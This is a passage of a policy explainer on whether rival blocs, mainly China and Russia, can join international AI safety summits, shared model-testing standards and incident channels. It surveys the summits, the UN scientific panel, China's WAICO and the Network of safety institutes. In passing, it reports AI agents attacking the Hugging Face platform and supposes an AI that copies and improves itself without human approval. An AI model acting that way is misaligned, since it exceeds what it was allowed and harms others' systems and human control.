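# Including rival blocs in international AI safety forums, evaluation standards and incident channels

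## What are the forums, standards and channels, and who counts as a rival?

Governments, companies and scientists in different countries cooperate on AI safety to prevent accidents with advanced AI, its misuse, and the loss of human control over it. This cooperation has been organised since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted governments at a summit at Bletchley Park. The states that took up the technical work afterwards were mostly the United States and countries friendly to it. People disagree about whether China, and Russia, which trails China in AI, can also take part, because each camp also sees AI as a source of military and economic strength.

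The governments at Bletchley declared that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature". A model from one country can do damage in another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that copies and improves itself without human approval. A state that found a reliable way to make this less likely would have reason to share it with its rivals, provided the method gave away no commercial or military secrets.

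That proviso is hard to meet because the knowledge needed to prevent harm can also help a competitor. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. This makes models better behaved but also more useful. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon requires details that no government wants a rival to have. Bucknall and colleagues list four such risks, including faster progress in dangerous capabilities and openings for sabotage.

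They also cite a case in which sharing worked. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop anyone detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Much of the disagreement about including rivals is over how much of AI safety resembles those devices and how much resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback.

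### What passes between the parties

Cooperation takes three forms. Parties share views in forums, tests under evaluation standards, and warnings through incident channels.

A forum is a place to exchange views and, often, to agree on a joint statement. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop interoperable safety tests, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. China did not sign, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, and Russia is not on the list of signatories either.

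An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The models that matter most here are frontier models, those among the most capable in existence at the time. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American developer Anthropic released in October 2024, was one of them then and is not one now. Two AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, examined it for US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They looked at its abilities in biology, cyber operations and software, and at its safety. (The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

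An evaluation standard is an agreement on what to test, how to run the test and how to report the result. It has to specify, among other things, how hard testers should work to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Otherwise two institutes can test the same model, get different scores, and have no way of knowing whether the gap comes from the model or the testing.

Even friendly institutes have to practise testing models together. Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions, on Llama-3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. One benchmark covered fourteen languages. According to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, technical experts met every week to coordinate the work. The participants knew that at least two of the benchmarks were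 probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. They went ahead because they wanted to learn how to run a joint test, rather than to discover anything new about Llama.

Llama-3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and test it. Outside testers, including those from rival states, don't need the developer's permission. This access may become more limited. Chinese developers worry that Washington will restrict or ban Chinese open-weight models, as Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

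An incident channel is a standing line on which one side warns the other of a serious AI accident or attack. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, though it was not clear which incidents it would cover, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is part of a wider dialogue between the two governments. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If it does, the dialogue will be a forum that covers both evaluation standards and an incident channel.

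Forums, standards and channels are still worth discussing separately, because a party gives up something different in each. A minister who signs a statement reveals little beyond a position. A shared test can reveal a model's weaknesses and how the other side's testers look for them. A party that sends a warning admits that something has gone wrong, perhaps while the problem is ongoing and a rival could exploit it. A government might reasonably welcome a competitor to a summit but refuse to share any tests with it. It might also want warnings most, despite what they expose, because they can be useful even between parties who agree on nothing else.

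### Parallel work and joint work

Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish coordination from collaboration, a distinction that applies to all three kinds. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, whose signatories affirmed a common intention without any joint effort to carry it out. Collaboration means that parties pursue a shared goal jointly, and their example is the test of OpenAI's model o1 that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published in December 2024. They use "cooperation" for both. They concede that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the terms are particularly useful when the parties are rivals, because coordination requires no access to the other side's models, staff or systems.

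In practice the line is blurry. When the same two institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few weeks earlier, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). That sounds closer to parallel work with an exchange of results. The Llama exercise, with one set of benchmarks and weekly meetings, is a clearer case of collaboration. An evaluation standard could work either way. Two rivals could agree on a specification and each test its own models, or their testers could work together. The first option would require far less of them, but each side would have to rely on the other's word for the results.

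### Who the rivals are

Here, a rival bloc is a group of states that treats another group as a strategic competitor. One such bloc is the United States and its allies. Its core in AI safety is roughly the group that endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six months later, most of them and Kenya launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco, with joint testing among its aims. China was not a founding member. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes.

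American law draws the boundary differently. Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign parties. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the newest such rule (BIS, 2026) because Chinese companies were remotely using advanced American chips that they may not buy, in data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it would provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from "Country Group D:5". The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch.

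Group D:5 comes as close as anything to an official American list of rivals. It consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The same rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, out of concern that dealers might divert them, even though Singapore helped found the Network and ran the Llama test with the Americans.

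China is the rival that matters most here because its companies build competitive models. Singh names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group among the companies that have released them recently. Russia counts as a rival more because of its military power and the embargo against it than because of its models. It does take some part in the diplomacy. In November 2026 Xi Jinping hosted the first summit of China, the United States and Russia, though analysts found the resulting declaration vague, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

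"Rival" describes the governments better than it describes the researchers. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner in AI safety and kept that position. Most American papers on AI safety, however, have no foreign co-author. The governments also do more than compete. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but on the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account that NDTV cited in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War With US*.

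### How a developer gets in

Most forums admit states, but companies build most frontier models. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Bessent called the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, "the responsibility of the OpenAI management". Washington could warn Beijing about such an incident only after the company reported it or the government found out on its own. It therefore matters how developers take part in these arrangements, which they can do in four ways: through their government, a national institute, an individual scientist, or their own signature.

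A government can speak for its developers, but a minister's signature on a statement of intent does not bind those developers. If the government does not sign, as China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, no company in the country can take part through its government, even if it wants to.

Developers can also take part in international testing through a national institute, which is a more technical route. Anthropic and OpenAI did so without needing a seat in a forum, because the American and British institutes examined their models before release. This route depends on the institute having partners abroad. A Chinese developer that opened its models to a domestic body would not reach the Network that way, since the Network started without a Chinese member.

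Individual scientists can take part in some forums that companies and officials find hard to join. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Western and Chinese academics together for track-two talks, in which experts do not represent their governments, and have produced several consensus statements. Experts also worked on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024, an effort by 30 countries, including the United States and China, together with the EU and the UN. Scientists can bring knowledge and arguments home from such meetings, but they usually cannot promise that their employers, let alone a whole industry, will act on them.

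Developers can also make commitments on their own behalf. At the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to what became the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and, according to the list in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, one Chinese developer, Zhipu. The next day, ministers issued a statement without the Chinese government.

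Eight months later the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. Officials generally refuse such licences (Malay Mail, 2025). The Commerce Department said it had added the entities because they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research (BIS, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025). Zhipu replied that it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards (Yicai Global, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). These claims can both be true, since a company can take care over the safety of its models and also do work that an army finds useful.

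The listing did not cancel Zhipu's signature. When the UK government updated its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* three weeks after the listing, the only change it noted was that more organisations had joined. But the listing made it harder to deal with Zhipu in any way that involves controlled software or technical knowledge, and MLex, in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), expected cooperation to suffer. The listing is also hard to reverse, because the responsible committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it (Federal Register, 2025).

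## Which government forums include both blocs?

American and Chinese officials have attended all four AI summits in the series that began in November 2023, but their governments signed the same text at only two. Both signed at Bletchley Park, China then did not sign the texts agreed in Seoul, the United States refused to sign the one in Paris, and both signed again in New Delhi. The two also meet at the United Nations, where every member state has a seat. China has founded its own AI organisation, which no member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

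The official texts of the summits give these signatories:

| Summit | Invited | Attended | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Governments from both blocs, including China | 28 countries and the EU; China was absent from a smaller session on testing | *Bletchley Declaration*: all 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024: leaders | Ten countries and the EU, without China | The same | *Seoul Declaration* and *Seoul Statement of Intent*: all of them |
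| Seoul, May 2024: ministers | A wider group, including China | The wider group, including China | *Seoul Ministerial Statement*: 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Governments from both blocs | Both, with the US vice-president and a Chinese vice-premier | *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*: about 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
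| New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments from both blocs | Both | *New Delhi Declaration*: 86 countries at its release, including the United States and China |

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, defended his invitation to China in a speech a few days before the Bletchley summit. He argued that no strategy for AI could be serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it left out one of the leading countries in the field. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wanted him to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control.

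The government dealt with this partly by dividing up the summit. China took part on the first day and signed the declaration, but ministers kept some sessions for countries they called like-minded. In one of those sessions, on the second day, ten countries, the EU and several AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent six months later, and the Network grew out of that statement.

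The division was more obvious at the Seoul summit. *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* (Landi, 2024) reports that China had no representative in the leaders' session, which Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, hosted by video link. The leaders agreed that their institutes would share research, including details about models they had studied. The British government pointed out that China was taking part in the wider summit, but China did not sign the statement that ministers issued the next day.

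These two absences have different causes. The hosts left China out of the leaders' session, but China chose not to sign the ministers' text. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), by two academics who write for a think tank run by China Daily, treats them as one problem. It argues that China stays out of Western-led coalitions because it wants to keep its distance from Western efforts to set global norms, and concludes that others must not exclude China. An invitation would address the exclusion but do little about the objection to Western norm-setting, since a country that objects to others writing the rules will probably want to help draft them as well as attend.

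The positions reversed at the Paris summit, which France and India chaired together. China signed the final statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. These objections conflicted, so a text that satisfied both allies would have been hard to write even without China.

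Two other changes since Seoul make the Paris result weak evidence about China. The United States had a new president, and the hosts had moved the subject from dangerous capabilities to access, sustainability and work. India went further in the same direction with a summit on AI's "impact". There the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but it still signed the New Delhi Declaration. The two positions are consistent because the declaration relies on voluntary initiatives and gives no one authority over American companies.

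### The United Nations route

No host chooses who attends the United Nations General Assembly, which is one reason China prefers it. Li and Li point to the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which came out of a conference hosted by China and supports the UN as the main platform for AI governance. The United States also used the General Assembly to promote its views in 2024. The Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July, both without a vote. By Li and Li's count, more than 140 countries supported the Chinese resolution.

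In August 2025 the Assembly went beyond statements and set up two standing arrangements. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. They are supposed to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year, without recommending policies. Their remit excludes military uses.

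To select the panel, the UN Secretary-General issues an open call, chooses 40 applicants based on expertise and regional and gender balance, and submits their names to the General Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel.

The cap of two limits the United States and China to at most four of the panel's 40 seats between them, even though they build most of the frontier models. This is a sensible rule if the aim is for most of the world to trust the panel, but less so if the aim is to bring together the people who know most about the newest models. Panel members can, however, consult outside experts.

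The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China, Russia and many of America's allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two American and two Chinese scientists sit on the panel. The Americans could join despite their government's opposition because governments do not nominate the members and no single government can block them.

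The second arrangement is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member state. Companies, researchers and civil society groups may also contribute. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It called for a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated text, so the first Dialogue was not meant to produce commitments. Governments are to look for "common understandings" in consultations linked to the second meeting, and those will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy.

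This makes the Dialogue easy to attend and easy to ignore. An American official can go to Geneva and object to the whole idea of global governance without blocking or accepting anything. That is an advantage for a government that wants to include rivals, since nobody has to walk out. But neither bloc can use the Dialogue to hold the other to a commitment, at least until 2027.

The UN panel may turn out to matter more, because scientists from both blocs have to approve a single account of the evidence, which can be useful even to governments that agree on little else. The precedent is the interim scientific report of May 2024, which experts from both blocs worked on. Compared with that effort, the panel has more members from developing countries and a firmer legal basis, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, opposed it when it began work.

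### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

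WAICO's planned work is mostly about development and standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a post-Soviet grouping of communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source software. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported on 9 November that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun emphasised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Safety is among WAICO's aims, but none of these functions involves testing frontier models or investigating accidents.

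Any state may join WAICO, which covers only civilian AI. Each member has one vote on its council, which tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority. These details come from *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), Anna Sytnik's analysis of the agreement in the newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik is a member of the expert council BRICS–Russia, which advises on Russia's part in the BRICS group of emerging economies.

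China therefore has no more formal power than Laos. Sytnik doubts that this will hold in practice, because equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government holds the treaty. WAICO has a council and a secretariat but no permanent body of independent scientists, even though it intends to help align technical standards. Members must settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration, and one donor may provide any share of the budget. These criticisms come from an analyst in a founding member state, who has no obvious reason to disparage the project.

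Membership has grown to 38 states. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was using that figure by 12 August, Sytnik writes, and none of the 38 belongs to the G7 or the EU. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia were among those that joined later, all signing on 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Among the BRICS countries, China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not.

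Many more governments came to Shanghai than joined WAICO. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the annual AI conference, which opened the day after the signing, attracted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was also there. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping had announced in 2023, and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, although it is not part of the UN.

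WAICO's legal position is still unsettled. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in early November 2026, and Guo spoke at the time of continuing to prepare the organisation for operation. Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance. Many other signatories have not finished ratifying, according to Sytnik. WAICO has a treaty, a host city and 38 signatories, but no record of activity yet.

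Western companies cannot become members, since only states can. They could still provide voluntary funding, if the council approves it, or take part in joint projects, from which the organisation can earn money. A company considering this would have to consider its home country's laws, including export controls, and how its government would react.

Washington's reaction is already causing difficulty for states that want to deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO a month later, which WAICO's agreement allows. But according to Sytnik, American officials have drafted a warning that countries which also join the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the coalition. The warning is only a draft, and Kazakhstan may be the first country to learn whether the United States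 will act on it. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica and helped found the Network, is still considering its invitation to WAICO. If Washington makes countries choose, the states best placed to carry information between the blocs will find it harder to do so.

### Where Russia takes part

Russia is not listed as a signatory from the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris AI summits, while Ukraine is listed for all three. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine and later opened its own AI treaty for signature. Russia can engage with the Western bloc on AI through organisations it joined long before they took up the subject, above all the UN.

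Russia also promotes its approach to AI through the UN Dialogue, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and meetings with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to Klerk.ru. At their September 2026 summit in Delhi, the BRICS leaders confirmed that they would act on an earlier statement about global AI governance, and their governments have begun to coordinate on standards and intellectual property. BRICS has no permanent AI body, however, and Sytnik expects WAICO to serve that purpose. She also advises Moscow to treat WAICO as one option among several and keep talking to other leading AI countries, which suggests that at least some Russian experts do not want Russia to depend entirely on Beijing.

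Russia's absence from the Western forums probably matters little for frontier models at present, since its developers are behind. It matters more for misuse, because an attacker can do harm with a model that somebody else built. But including Russia would require governments to negotiate about accidents and cyberattacks with a state that is at war with Ukraine, which has signed most of the same texts. None of the summit hosts seems to have thought the benefit outweighed this drawback in the first three years.

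Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin could have addressed the issue themselves when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their declaration does not mention AI. Its four points, which Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) printed in Romanian, are reform of the UN, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials before international courts, and nuclear risk. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists substantially the same topics.

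Accounts of the Shenzhen summit place the discussion of AI in the talks between Trump and Xi. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were a good thing, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He did not attribute the view to Putin. The three men may have discussed AI in private, since Xinhua describes a broad exchange on the international situation, but they made no commitments on it.

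The nuclear part of the declaration is the closest the leaders came to a model for AI. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. Wang Yi added that the three countries would stay in contact at working level. Those officials could in principle discuss AI too, which would give Russia its first small forum on the subject with both Washington and Beijing, although nothing the leaders announced suggests such a plan so far.

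### Trump and Xi on global rules

On the same day, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States, China and Russia, that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He said he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements that needed very careful management. Trump has repeatedly rejected broad international governance of AI and has warned that it could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

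By contrast, when Xi met Trump he called for more communication and coordination between the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. He had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards at the Shanghai conference in July.

Trump and Xi do differ, but less than their two speeches suggest. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" at their meeting. At APEC he objected to regulation by international bodies. That does not conflict with talks between two governments, and his administration had already agreed to a US–China AI dialogue in September. The ministry's account includes no specific safety mechanism that the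 two leaders agreed on, and Xi's call for coordination is so far about as general as Trump's remark on guardrails.

Each position also suits the interests of the country that holds it. American companies lead the field, so global rules would mostly restrict them. China would gain more from rules that give it a part in setting standards and limit American restrictions on its access to technology. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that in July Xi spoke against both stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This is a familiar Chinese objection to export controls. A government that accepted Xi's invitation to write common rules should expect to discuss chips as well as safety.

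This suggests that the United States is more likely to discuss AI safety with China directly than in a forum of 100 countries, and that China would like to do both. It doesn't mean that either leader is insincere about the dangers. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the National Committee on United States–China Relations, says that observers expect the two presidents to meet again at the G20 in December.

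### Do wide forums produce weaker texts?

A common argument against including rivals is that it weakens the group's agreements. When every government must consent, the drafters have to satisfy the most reluctant one. If this is right, the United States and its allies would get stronger commitments by meeting alone.

The New Delhi summit is good evidence for the argument. Its declaration has more signatories than those of the other three summits, and it contains no concrete obligations. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, agreed to sign in New Delhi the same week that its delegate rejected global governance. The simplest explanation is that the declaration required nothing that the United States did not already want to do.

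The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They resolved to identify the risks together, build their own policies in response and support an international network of scientific research. The declaration isn't binding, but it addresses dangerous models more directly than the Paris statement, which about twice as many countries signed and whose priorities included narrowing digital divides and making AI sustainable. Each new host changed both the number of signatories and the agenda, so it is hard to separate their effects on the text.

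Seoul offers a cleaner comparison because the leaders and the ministers met within two days of each other under the same hosts. The leaders, who were the smaller group, agreed on cooperation between institutes, including sharing details about models. The ministers, who represented more than twice as many countries, agreed to identify thresholds for unacceptable risk. Both agreements were statements of intention. If anything, the ministers took on the harder question, but China did not sign, so the case shows only that a wide group can agree on something specific when the main rival is not a signatory.

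The legally strongest text came from a fairly narrow group. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) binds the states that ratify it to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. (Li and Li give the number as 57, which is the number of states that negotiated it.) But the convention does not cover national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all the frontier models. The drafters secured a binding treaty partly by leaving out the questions on which rival blocs most need an agreement.

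Georgia was one of those ten and has since also signed the WAICO agreement, so governments do not always treat the two camps' texts as alternatives.

A small group can also produce a weak agreement if its members are reluctant to commit. Only three governments wrote the Shenzhen declaration, and Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The three disagree about too much to agree on a demanding text. China in particular has long refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller.

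The UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, created a scientific panel with a fixed size, a method of appointment and a duty to report every year, then appointed its members over American opposition. It could do this because it needed only a majority. WAICO's council will be able to act similarly with a two-thirds vote. A summit text, by contrast, applies only to governments that sign it, so a host who wants both the United States and China to sign must write something both will accept.

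The claim about wide membership is therefore partly right. Adding a rival tends to weaken a text when the forum needs everyone's agreement and the rivals' interests conflict on the subject. It does much less harm when the forum can vote, or when members only have to study a problem together. Voting also has limits. The Assembly could outvote the United States on the panel, but it cannot make American developers give the panel any information.

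A narrow Western forum loses less by excluding China than people sometimes suppose, and also gains less, because summit commitments are voluntary with or without China. No summit text obliges a government to open a model to foreign testers or to warn another government of an accident. This is true even of the small groups at Bletchley and Seoul, which got further on testing than any forum that included China.

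## Should China join the network of AI safety institutes?

China has never been a member of the Network. Full membership would be hard to justify now, because China has no independent body that tests frontier models and could take responsibility for the results. The case for letting individual Chinese institutes join specific projects is stronger, although both sides would gain less from this.

### The Network since San Francisco

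Ten members launched the Network on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A technical body represents each member, either a safety institute or a government office that does similar work. Germany and Italy endorsed the plan in Seoul but take part only through the EU.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists four priorities: research on the risks of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways to interpret the results, and the inclusion of countries "in all regions of the world". Nothing in the statement excludes China. It also commits members to little, since all four priorities come with a qualification such as "as appropriate".

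Some Chinese experts attended parts of the San Francisco meeting as individuals, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). It is still unclear why their government was absent. China had no institute to send at the time. The organisers may also have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared that they would announce an institute and then not be invited.

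The United States was the Network's first chair and promised it $11 million. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that about a third of that was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which has since lost most of its capacity. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

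The Network's new name leaves out "safety", which Washington had already dropped from its own institute's name. This may make cooperation with rivals slightly easier, because two governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on which of its abilities are dangerous. But the same ten members were still listed when the Network met in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then they had completed their first guidance on good testing practice, which is public and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and elicit a model's full ability.

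### What CnAISDA is

Eight existing bodies formed CnAISDA in February 2025. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two are under the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development and a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

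It mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the Chinese government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has acted as its public voice, said it had government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up to the Carnegie study by the same three researchers, reports that an official from China's main economic planning agency later confirmed this. But its exact relationship to the government was still unclear, and it had no staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

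Singer and colleagues think the government chose a coalition to avoid choosing a single institution. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding to become the national institute, and some set up websites claiming the title. The coalition included most of the leading institutions but left out the two cities' new municipal safety institutes. Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing bodies.

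The choice of members also suggests that safety was not the only aim. The China Center for Information Industry Development has little connection to AI and mostly serves industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent economic development. CnAISDA's Chinese name also puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the order in its English name.

At its launch in Paris, CnAISDA proposed that the UN be the central platform for governance and that safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. It also called for warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. In July 2025 it reissued a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first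 version, did not sign the second.

CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered many of the same dangers as British and American ones, and used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. CAICT runs its own safety assessments, and invited Chinese companies to register for the first batch of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

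Contact between these bodies and the Network's members has been limited. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations by mid-2025, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people attended, including members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean conference delegations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The organisers did not say whether any of them worked for a safety institute.

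### What the Network would gain

The simplest reason to admit China is that its companies build some of the world's most capable models. The network would know more about those models if it included Chinese testers.

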